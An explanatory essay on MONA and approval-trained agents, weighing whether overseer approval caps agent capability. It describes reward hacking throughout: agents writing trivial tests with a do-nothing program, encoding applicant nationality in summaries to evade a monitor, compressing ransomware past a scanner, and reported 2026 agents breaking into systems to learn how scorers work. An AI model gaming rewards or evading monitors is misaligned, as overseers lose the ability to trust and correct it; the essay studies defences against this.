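# Familiarity bias and the capability ceiling of approval-trained agents

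## How approval training works and why it might favour the familiar

Approval training teaches an artificial agent which actions to take. An overseer, who may be a person, a group or another AI model, scores each action by estimating how useful it will be later, without seeing what it leads to. Researchers call this estimate approval. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely.

That last condition is there for safety, but it causes a problem when the agent finds a better plan than its overseer would. Suppose an agent that runs a small company thinks of an unusual business plan. The overseer has to score the plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. If she is unsure about it, she may score it below an ordinary plan, and the agent will then learn to propose ordinary plans. Daniel Filan raised a case like this in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the inventors of an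 approval method called MONA. Filan suggested that scepticism about a weird plan could leave the business agent performing worse, even with a simulator forecasting very good results. The severity of the problem depends on how the training works.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Approval training is a variant of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. At step $i$ the agent is in a state $s_i$, takes an action $a_i$, receives a reward $r(s_i, a_i)$ and moves to the next state. An episode is a full run of steps, ending at step $T$. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onward.

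Ordinary RL credits each action with everything that follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$a_i = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the value of the state the action leads to, which is the sum of later rewards, averaged over the ways the episode might go. A discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) can make distant rewards count for less. Most of the power of RL comes from the second term. A chess move that gives up a queen earns no immediate reward, but if games that contain it tend to end in wins, training credits the move, even if nobody understands why the sacrifice works.

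The same process also passes credit back to moves that nobody wanted. Designers rarely write a reward that matches their intentions exactly, and an agent that is good at collecting reward tends to find the gaps. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what the user would like to hear. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return, with no single step being enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues built a toy example on a grid, where the agent should push one box into a hole and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can instead block the camera first and then push in two boxes. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but ordinary RL credits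 it with the reward for the second box.

The MONA team worries more about multi-step hacks because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead the agent into situations no human has experienced. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary RL does not stay within that area, as AlphaGo showed in 2016 when its move 37 baffled top Go players. That did no harm, since the rules of Go determine who wins. Where the reward is less exact, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Research on scalable oversight tries to expand the range of strategies overseers can understand by giving them better tools and assistants, while MONA tries to keep the agent within the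 existing range.

### Foresight from the overseer

The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Myopic optimization means that training credits each action only with its own immediate reward; the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count, shrinks to one. Used alone, this would often give a short-sighted agent. So the overseer supplies the missing foresight in the form of approval, and the objective becomes

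$$a_i = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Both objectives therefore contain a term about the future. In a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the source of that term "foresight-via-optimization" in ordinary RL and "foresight-via-reward" in MONA. An ordinary RL agent learns which actions work out later by trying them and receiving the later rewards, whereas a MONA agent learns only which actions the overseer predicted would work out.

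A hypothetical sales agent can run a normal advertising campaign, which will bring in 5 units of profit next quarter, or try an odd scheme, which will bring in 9. Neither earns anything today. The overseer expects 5 from the campaign but only 4 from the scheme, because she cannot see how it would work. Under ordinary RL, the agent tries both and learns from the profits to choose the scheme. Under MONA, it learns to choose the campaign, because the overseer's estimate for it is higher. If the scheme's profit would have come from a clever use of idle stock, choosing the campaign forgoes 4 units. If it would have come from doctored accounts, MONA has prevented a fraud without the overseer having to detect it, because she rated the scheme lower simply for not seeing why it was a good idea.

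Farquhar and colleagues formalise the safety argument with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate next state, the immediate reward and the approval, while an ordinary RL agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Single-step hacking therefore remains possible, because the MONA agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is. They claim only that training no longer pushes the agent to set up multi-step hacks. An agent might still stumble into one if every step happened to look good.

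For this to hold, approval must not depend on what the action actually brings about. The overseer can otherwise evaluate the action as thoroughly as she likes, for example by asking the agent to explain itself, opening a prediction market or commissioning thousands of hours of research. But if she let each episode play out and then set $r^A$ equal to the rewards that came in, the second formula would turn back into the first, and the multi-step hacks would return. Weaker kinds of dependence can also cause hacking, which reappeared when approval was based on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. It is still sensible to let the overseer see an action's immediate result. One of the paper's authors, replying to a reader under the blog post, recommended this for computer-using agents so that the overseer can catch a wrong click.

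### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea of approval training is about a decade older than the name. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing an outcome. His essay *Learn policies or goals?*, on the website Arbital, lists an early objection that such an agent's decisions can never be better than the overseer's own judgment. Christiano's reply was bootstrapping, in which the overseer uses another approval-directed agent as an assistant, so the relevant judgment is that of the pair.

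Holden Karnofsky later took up the proposal as "process-based supervision", crediting mainly Christiano and citing a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the organisation Ought. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes admits that he misread Karnofsky at first and needed a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what he meant. Machine-learning researchers began to use "process supervision" for something weaker, in which a rater scores every step but training still maximizes the sum of the scores. This leaves an incentive for multi-step hacking, because an agent can still accept a poor score on one step to get a better one later. Lindner told Filan that much of the early work on MONA was sorting out this terminology, and he did not claim that the underlying ideas were new. The method appeared under its present name in January 2025. The paper by Farquhar and colleagues,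 published that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, added a precise objective and experiments, including two with language models.

### Familiar, foreseeable and imitable actions

An approval-trained agent might miss out on actions unlike those the overseer knows, actions whose value she cannot predict, or actions she would not take herself. People easily confuse these categories, but they are different.

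An action is imitable here if the overseer would take it. Training an agent to imitate limits it to such actions, and can limit it further. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano gives an extreme example in which a person can move only by walking and a machine only by crawling, so a machine that has to pass for the person cannot move at all. An overseer who scores usefulness can approve of crawling, since she can see that it gets the machine across the room. Farquhar and colleagues do describe a strict form of approval that is close to imitation, in which the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves an action only to the extent that it would help her do so. They think this is probably too conservative. In the version they prefer, she predicts how useful the action will be given that the agent will carry on, and she need not be able to carry out the plan herself. For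 example, she could approve an agent's plan to read ten thousand contracts overnight, even though she could not do so herself.

They also prove a result that distinguishes approval from imitation. Suppose approval exactly equals the reward an expert would go on to collect if she took over after the action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because each step is the best available move given an expert continuation. A perfect imitator can only match her. The theorem assumes accurate scores, so it doesn't cover an overseer who misjudges strange actions.

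An action is foreseeable if the overseer can predict its value, even without being certain of the outcome. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. This is fairly easy while the AI knows little, but it becomes hard when the AI has read more than the overseer and noticed more in what it read.

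An action is familiar when it resembles what the overseer already knows, but this is a poor guide to whether the overseer can foresee its value. A mathematician can check a proof that takes a bizarre, unfamiliar route line by line and see that it succeeds. An advertising campaign that a manager has run for twenty years is familiar and imitable, but its value is nearly unforeseeable if the manager has no idea how much it brings in.

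The safety argument for MONA depends on these distinctions, but they are not always explicit in it. Lindner told Filan that the first steps of a multi-step hack tend to look very odd for the task, and that an overseer who had no idea a hack was under way would still react with something like "this is weird and I don't know why I should specifically up-weight this". "This is weird" is about familiarity, while not knowing why the step deserves credit is about foreseeability. If the overseer withholds approval because she can't see why the step deserves credit, a strange plan with a good explanation can still win approval. If she withholds it because the step is weird, explanation may not help, and she will reject the brilliant business plan along with the hack. A commenter under the blog post suggested building in some of this caution on purpose, by having raters prefer many steps that each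 make sense to one leap they cannot follow, even when the leap is correct. That rule penalizes what the rater cannot understand, which is not quite the same as penalizing what she has not seen before.

### Two separate claims

Familiarity bias is the tendency of an uncertain overseer to score an unfamiliar action below a familiar one that is no better, or is even worse. The capability ceiling is a separate claim, that an approval-trained agent can achieve no better results than its overseer's foresight allows. An overseer with no bias can still impose such a ceiling.

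Suppose the overseer must score two strange actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 2, and cannot tell them apart. She scores both at 6, which is a fair estimate. She also knows that a routine action is worth 7, so the agent learns that one and misses the action worth 10. If the routine action were worth only 5, the agent would learn to take the strange actions, but nothing in its training would favour the good one over the bad one. The agent is limited by the overseer's inability to tell the two apart. This limit disappears if she has perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the MONA agent's own policy is the best possible.

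A bias against unfamiliar actions does not necessarily limit the agent, because its choice depends only on how the actions rank. If an overseer takes 2 points off a strange plan she would otherwise rate at 9, it still ranks above a routine plan rated at 5. The agent can even do better than she could foresee while the bias persists, because MONA's objective includes an immediate reward as well as approval. Suppose she takes a point off any programming trick she has not met before, while a timer measures how fast the code runs. If an unfamiliar trick earns 4 points for speed, the agent learns it despite the deduction, and the code runs faster than she would have predicted. However, Lindner told Filan that the immediate reward will often be zero for the intermediate steps of a plan, and on those steps the agent can learn only from the overseer's approval.

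## The case that the ceiling is high enough and worth accepting

The main defenders of approval training accept that it has a ceiling. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano discusses agents, including approval-directed ones, that serve their user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He concedes that "they only have as much foresight as the user", and adds that in some sense this is why they are robust.

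Christiano uses "robust" to mean that such an agent can misunderstand people quite badly and still behave acceptably. It needs only the vaguest idea of its user to guess that she would not approve of being killed. If it gets her preferences somewhat wrong, it will still do things like ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, and she can then correct the rest. Limited foresight helps because the agent doesn't act on long-range plans that its user can't follow. Christiano writes that the agent does not take an action if people can't see how it helps them.

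The drawback is that the agent behaves wisely only if its user is wise. Christiano says users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, and admits this sounds demanding. He thinks it may be realistic, because a user can draw on every available technology, including other such agents, and can delegate the judging to people she trusts. He also thinks it would be fine for a user to take a few days to evaluate a decision the agent made in a few seconds. He intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today.

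Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar trade, in which the agent misses both the harmful and the brilliant strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Which effect matters more, they write, depends on the stakes on each side and on how likely training is to find each kind of strategy.

Suppose that nine in ten of the baffling strategies ordinary RL would find are brilliant, with a gain of 10 each, and that one in ten is harmful. If the overseer can't tell them apart, she should refuse them all only if the harmful one would cause a loss of more than 90. Nothing in a board game does that much harm, so refusing would be silly. For an agent that controls a company's payments, a loss nine times the size of a typical gain is easy to imagine. The share of harmful strategies may also grow over time. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when a reward differs from what the designers want, the highest-scoring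 strategies drift further from what they want as RL gets better at searching. This is why they can think that refusing baffling strategies is a poor trade for weak agents and a good one for strong agents.

### Why they expect superhuman agents anyway

The MONA paper argues that an approval-trained agent can go well beyond what its overseer would have thought of, mainly because judging an idea is easier than having it. Few people would accept the ceiling if the agent were limited to the overseer's own ideas. Lindner told Filan that he finds it far easier to evaluate research proposals than to write them. He often tells a student that an idea is great and that someone should do it, although he would not have thought of it himself. He infers that an agent trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers would improve it further.

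A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals whose quality follows a bell curve, with the overseer's own proposals at the average. The best of the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and an overseer who judges perfectly will pick it. If her ratings correlate only 0.5 with true quality, her favourite will still be about 1.25 standard deviations above average. Training then makes proposals like her favourite more common, so the next hundred start from a higher average. Even a mediocre judge can therefore improve on her own work, if her errors are unrelated to what makes the best proposals good. Lindner's example shows only that he recognises ideas he thinks are great. Such ideas can still fail, so the example doesn't establish that this condition holds.

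The authors also expect an agent to benefit from its speed and scale, as in the example of the ten thousand contracts. The agent could also propose something new and explain why it would work. But Farquhar and colleagues note that such explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, presumably because training then rewards persuasive explanations as well as good plans.

Lindner claims that MONA agents could be significantly superhuman, and good enough to do things like automate research on AI alignment, without many of the risks. He does not claim that they would match ordinary RL at its best. He told Filan that outcome-based training might reach a higher level with luck or with an exact reward, and that it was "super hard to say" how good MONA agents could get. The ceiling is therefore high enough for particular purposes, but not for someone who wants the best possible agent.

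### What the theorems establish

Farquhar and colleagues use standard RL theorems to derive their two guarantees, one for an overseer with perfect foresight and one for an overseer who predicts an expert's results. For a task with a fixed last step, one can also check the guarantees by working backwards from that step. To keep the notation short, let future rewards count in full, and let $s'$ be the state that follows an action.

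Their Theorem C.3 concerns ideal approval. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward that any agent could expect to collect from state $s$ onward. The overseer's approval of an action is ideal if it equals the average of $V^*(s')$ over the states the action might lead to. The agent then chooses

$$a = \operatorname{argmax}_a \left( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid a] \right)$$

On the last step there is no later reward to consider, so the agent acts optimally by taking the action with the highest immediate reward. Now suppose the agent acts optimally from the next step onward. The sum in the formula is then what it will collect if it takes action $a$ now, so choosing the action with the largest sum is optimal from the present step too. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that the agent is optimal throughout.

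This proves that myopic optimization doesn't by itself reduce performance, and that any loss must come from the approval. It doesn't show that the ceiling is high in practice, because an overseer who knew $V^*$ would already know the value of every position under perfect play. The paper calls the result an existence proof.

Theorem C.4 asks for less. Let $V^E(s)$ be the reward that a particular expert would collect if she took over in state $s$, and let approval equal the average of $V^E(s')$. Call the agent's choice $a_M$, the expert's choice $a_E$ and the agent's own expected reward $V^M$. Suppose that the agent does at least as well as the expert from the next step onward. Then

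$$\begin{aligned} V^M(s) &= r(s,a_M) + \mathbb{E}[V^M(s') \mid a_M] \\ &\ge r(s,a_M) + \mathbb{E}[V^E(s') \mid a_M] \\ &\ge r(s,a_E) + \mathbb{E}[V^E(s') \mid a_E] = V^E(s) \end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the supposition. The third follows because $a_M$ has the highest sum of immediate reward and approval, so its sum is at least that of the expert's choice. On the last step the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so it does at least as well as the expert there, and the argument again works backward from that step to the first. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, her value is an average of their sums, which cannot exceed the highest sum.

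The agent can improve on the expert's choice at every step, so the gains may add up over a long task.

However, the theorem sets only a minimum, and an accurate overseer can still keep the agent close to it. Suppose a chess expert must score two moves. A quiet move wins 60% of the time. A sacrifice wins 90% of the time if the right follow-up comes next, and 20% otherwise. The expert would miss the follow-up. If her approval of a move equals her own chance of winning from there, she scores the quiet move at 0.6 and the sacrifice at 0.2, and the agent learns the quiet move. Both scores are exactly right as predictions of how she would do, so neither uncertainty nor a bias against sacrifices explains the result.

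The theorem still holds, since the agent wins 60% of its games from this position and so would the expert. But the agent might well have found the follow-up to the sacrifice. Once the follow-up is on the board, the expert may be able to win 90% of the time, and she would then give it a high score. An agent trained on her approval would play the follow-up if it ever reached that position. It never does, because she scores the sacrifice as if she will be the one to continue, whereas ideal approval would score it at 0.9.

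Farquhar and colleagues prefer to let the overseer assume that the agent will carry on. If she thinks the agent will find the follow-up with probability $p$, she expects the sacrifice to win with probability $0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$. This is greater than 0.6 only if

$$0.7p > 0.4, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

The ceiling now depends on how much the overseer trusts the agent's skill. If she has seen it find many such follow-ups, she will approve the sacrifice; otherwise, she may refuse a winning move. This trust also weakens the safety argument a little. She might approve the sacrifice because the agent usually finds a follow-up, without knowing what it will be, and then she no longer fully understands the plan she is rewarding.

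### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two-step episodes. They trained some agents with ordinary RL and others with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first. The first-step reward served as approval. They then compared the observed reward, which was used in training, with a ground-truth reward that measured what the designers wanted.

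In Test-driven Development, the agent received a simple programming problem described in words. It wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. An agent could therefore do well by writing tests that were correct but very easy. The ground-truth reward came from high-quality tests that the agent never saw.

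Across ten random seeds per method, ordinary RL reached a higher observed reward than MONA but a lower ground-truth reward. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary RL agent asked to sort a list wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

This is partly due to the model that scored the tests. If it had scored only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test would have earned as much as ten varied ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer the varied ones. Lindner told Filan that the scorer probably also favored fuller tests, much as a person would find it "kind of weird" to see the same test every time, so a preference for ordinary-looking work helped in this case.

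The Loan Application task used fictional people who each wanted to borrow $5,000. The researchers labelled an applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made everyone with an "accept" label Welsh and everyone with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always did. The agent first summarised the application, with a monitor penalising any hint of nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. It earned 1 point for matching the label and lost 1 point otherwise. Without nationality, the best average reward was

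$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The designers wanted an agent that stopped at this limit, because they considered using nationality unfair. Over five seeds, the MONA agents reached about 0.4, while the ordinary RL agents went well above it and hardly ever triggered the monitor. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary RL agents did much worse and the MONA agents were unaffected. The ordinary RL agents had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone when the applicant was English.

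The researchers also checked whether this hack needed both steps by giving the summaries to a frozen model that had not trained with the agent. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any such model reacts to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent became much better than the frozen model at reading its own summaries, which suggests it had learned to coordinate the two steps.

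In both experiments, MONA prevented a hack that ordinary RL learned from the same rewards. The experiments don't test whether MONA would miss a brilliant strategy, because neither task had one. Every strategy that beat MONA on observed reward was a hack, and the best honest strategies, such as sorting the list or comparing income with expenses, were easy for any overseer to understand. The programming problems were so easy that the researchers had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave it something to learn. Much of its improvement under MONA probably came from competence it already had.

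The loan experiment also made little use of approval, even though the limits of approval are what would create a ceiling. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The first-step reward did not encourage an informative summary either. Lindner told Filan that the team had expected to need a reward for informative summaries and was surprised that it didn't. He thinks the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat nearly everything that mattered. With a long file and a tight word limit, the agent would have needed more foresight.

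Lindner accepts that the paper hardly shows a trade-off between safety and performance. He regards the tasks as "model organisms", simple settings built to produce a particular failure, and says the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations. In a third task, which the researchers left out of their main results, two agents could have profited by taking turns to win auctions at very low prices. Ordinary RL agents sometimes tried this but settled on the same honest bidding as the MONA agents, so the task did not produce the failure it was built to show. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning set-up. To measure what MONA gives up, a task would need an exact score, enough steps for real planning, and good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee.

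### When to use MONA

Farquhar and colleagues called MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and their work too inconsequential, for reward hacking to cause a catastrophe before someone noticed and fixed it. They recommended that developers first try harder to monitor and detect hacking. They expected MONA to become valuable once agents worked on tasks with vague criteria for success, where people could not trust their evaluation of either the outcome or the steps.

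They expect monitoring to fail eventually because ordinary RL can teach an agent to evade it. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic scanner spots the malicious code. If the developers then train on the scanner's verdict, ordinary RL may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer, even if she had never thought about compression. The authors compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

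For this reason, they recommend considering MONA earlier in special cases where a developer cares deeply about some safety property, cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures, and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also conclude from the loan experiment that developers who don't use MONA but do train a system against a monitor should avoid ordinary RL over the full episode, unless they can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning.

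Part of the case for waiting was that agents were too weak for their hacks to matter, which is no longer safe to assume. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations, in one case apparently to learn how the scorer worked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, had already described agents that exploit their environments and game their evaluators over several steps, and it listed MONA among the possible remedies.

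The reported cases don't settle whether developers should now use MONA. People found them, so they are not examples of the undetectable hacking that most worried the authors, although nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. They also happened during evaluations, and MONA changes only what an agent learns in training. MONA would have helped if training had rewarded similar multi-step tricks and the agents had carried the habit into the evaluations. There is some support for this possibility. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, reports findings that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to worse behaviour, such as sabotage. If single-step hacks can have the same effect, though, MONA would leave part of the cause in place.

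So the 2026 record strengthens the argument for using MONA in the special cases, and for testing it on realistic agents now instead of waiting for stronger ones. It has less bearing on whether the ceiling is high enough, because more frequent hacking makes ordinary RL a worse option but doesn't show how many good strategies an overseer would fail to approve.

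## The case that the ceiling is too low

Steven Byrnes suspects that an overseer would fail to approve so many good strategies that an approval-trained agent could achieve nothing important. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he calls this an "alignment tax", the capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. Here the tax is the gap between an approval-trained system and the most powerful AI a company could build without that constraint. Byrnes expects the gap to be very large once AI is powerful enough to transform society, and possibly infinite, meaning that the approval-trained system could do nothing significant. He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the AIs of 2023, which were poor at figuring things out.

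His estimate depends on his assumption that powerful AI will plan with its own model of the world and learn by RL, somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime. He warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models, the systems Farquhar and colleagues tested. He also worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't tried hard enough to find.

### A plan the overseer cannot parse

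Byrnes returned to Christiano's approval-directed agents in a 2026 post, starting from a problem that the researcher Abram Demski described in 2018. The problem is that an agent that tries to maximize a person's evaluation has a reason to deceive or manipulate her. An approval-directed agent instead judges each plan by her current standards before acting on it. The agent would reject a plan to brainwash her into giving high scores because she dislikes the idea now, even though she would be pleased afterwards.

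No real person could judge all these plans, since, as Byrnes points out, even one human going about the day considers several plans a second, and a useful AI would consider vastly more. The agent would therefore need a learned imitation of the overseer inside its own thinking, and Byrnes argues that this ties the agent closely to what she knows. In his example, an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The imitation can't evaluate this plan, because the overseer has no idea what the words mean. Asking the agent to explain may not help, because it might have to explore the resonances for months before it understood them well enough to explain them, and it needs approval before it starts.

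MONA avoids part of this problem because its overseer scores the action an agent proposes, not every thought that led to it. Byrnes noted in 2023 that an agent could brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody understood before being scored, as long as it couldn't affect the outside world in the meantime. A MONA agent could therefore work on the resonances in private, then propose a design for a device and show the calculations behind it. The overseer would only have to understand the proposal. If she couldn't, or if the agent needed a laboratory to make progress, she would still face the problem Byrnes describes.

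Byrnes wants to keep the protection against manipulation without the limit on competence, and he finds a possible model in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Thinking of himself as honest gives him immediate pleasure, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he won't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, because as soon as he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This imagined Hugh serves the same purpose as the overseer's imitation.

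Hugh does not need to be good at Alex's job. Replying to a reader, Byrnes imagined a string theorist whose conduct is partly shaped by his admiration for Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could evaluate string theory. Imagining what they would approve of might stop him from faking a result, but his ability in physics comes from his own learning. An agent with this kind of motivation could explore the resonances freely, as long as it did so honestly.

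The drawback is that people would again be relying on plans they don't understand, and their safety would depend on whether the agent had acquired the right character. The same reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes had no solution, and wrote that the post contained no plan for aligning AI and that he didn't know whether the analogy led to one. Human pride is some evidence that a capable mind can defer to an imagined judge who knows less, but nobody has shown how to build such a mind reliably.

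### Missing context

Byrnes's 2023 objections apply to MONA more directly, because they concern proposals the overseer can easily read. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer hasn't been working on the project all along, as the agent has, and she can't tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy and the design so far.

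She also has to judge whether the email advances the project, not just whether it is reasonable, because an approval-trained agent chooses its next step only by how it will look, not by whether it helps build the aeroplane. Byrnes concludes that her audit must pick out the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it. Suppose she passes 99% of useful proposals and 1% of useless ones. If one proposal in a thousand is useful, she will pass about ten useless ones for each useful one, or about ten thousand if only one in a million is useful.

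Byrnes thinks the project would then go worse than if the overseer did it herself, unless her audits came close to redoing all of it. Theorem C.4 guarantees that the agent does at least as well as an expert, but it assumes accurate scores, so it doesn't rule this out.

He expects the agent to be especially bad at gathering information. In his example, an AI working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure how to calculate a legal safety limit and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. Suppose a mistake would cost $10,000. If the agent has a 20% chance of making one, the standard is worth up to $2,000. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth at most $10. The overseer reads the same request in either case and can't see how uncertain the agent is. Training therefore favours questions she thinks an agent might need answered, which may not be the ones this agent needs answered.

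These examples assume that useless proposals are common and that only approval filters them out. A language model that has already learned a lot of engineering from human writing may propose mostly sensible steps from the start. The overseer can also correct some of her mistakes. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's inventors, discussed an agent that books a restaurant table and wins approval for clicking the wrong link. On the next step the overseer sees the history and approves going back, so Shah expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. That works when a mistake does little harm and shows up at once, but a pointless question to a bolt supplier may never look like a mistake.

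### Why not ask the overseer?

A reader of the MONA blog post raised a different worry. When the overseer is itself an AI, one could skip the training and let it choose the actions. The reader described three ways that MONA might turn out:

- The agent picks whatever the overseer would have picked, because those actions look obviously correct to it.
- The agent picks actions that seem impressive but are useless, in which case asking the overseer would give better results with almost no reward hacking.
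- The agent picks clever, useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of.

Only the last would clearly justify the training. An agent that only matches the overseer could still save money, though, if she takes days to score an action that it can choose in seconds. The reader suggested comparing MONA with an overseer who chooses the actions herself and can undo them if the results look bad.

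Shah replied that the existing experiments already pointed to clever, useful actions. Ground-truth reward rose during MONA training in both the programming and the loan tasks. The agent starts training as the original model, so if the overseer is that same model, the starting score is roughly what the overseer would get by doing the task itself, and the trained agent beat that score.

Shah cautioned that only the agent in the programming task had the "bad programmer" instruction, so the overseer was stronger and might have written better code from the outset. He said he would still bet on the same result with a powerful model not yet trained heavily for coding, since judging whether a single test is correct is fairly easy.

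Shah also acknowledged that some of the feedback, such as whether the loan decisions were right, didn't come from an AI overseer. In the loan task this probably explains the whole improvement, because the monitor gave no feedback on who would repay. The results show that a MONA agent can outperform its starting model, but not that an overseer can recognise a good idea it would not have had itself, which the case for superhuman MONA agents relies on.

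### States no human has seen

One argument against multi-step plans was that they can lead an agent into states no human has experienced. Another reader asked whether a benign superhuman agent wouldn't routinely enter such states too, and it surely would. Giving a patient the first dose of a new kind of drug creates such a state, and so does running a city on a new source of power for the first time. An agent that avoided all such states would fail to provide most of the benefits people want from advanced AI.

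Under MONA, the overseer can follow a project into new territory if her understanding keeps up, because she only has to see, at each step, why the next action is useful. This becomes difficult when the agent moves faster than she can learn. After fifty steps, she may know the situation only through the agent's reports. She can then slow the agent down while she catches up, which delays the project, or approve its next step on trust, which gives up some of the safety.

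### The mathematics results of 2026

How much humanity would lose by accepting the ceiling depends partly on how many good strategies people cannot foresee. The best recent evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an unreleased model, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, the model took 88 hours and used up to 10,000 agents.

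OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts, which it selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Later that month it announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logical problems are, is false. It also claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces.

The proofs have not been fully checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

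Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the claimed result. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

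The Yang–Mills proof raised a similar problem. A committee of five physicists accepted it in November. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support the claim, so they had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official prize rules exclude this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results.

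Even the results that hold up are an uncertain measure of what would be lost under a ceiling, because people might have reached some of them anyway. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of language models. They had a breakthrough in mid-August, about two weeks before OpenAI heard rumours of progress and launched its own attempt. OpenAI said it had not seen their work, but it could not rule out that data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Some mathematicians also question the worth of results that come without understanding, and Terence Tao compared the experience to watching the first and last ten minutes of a film.

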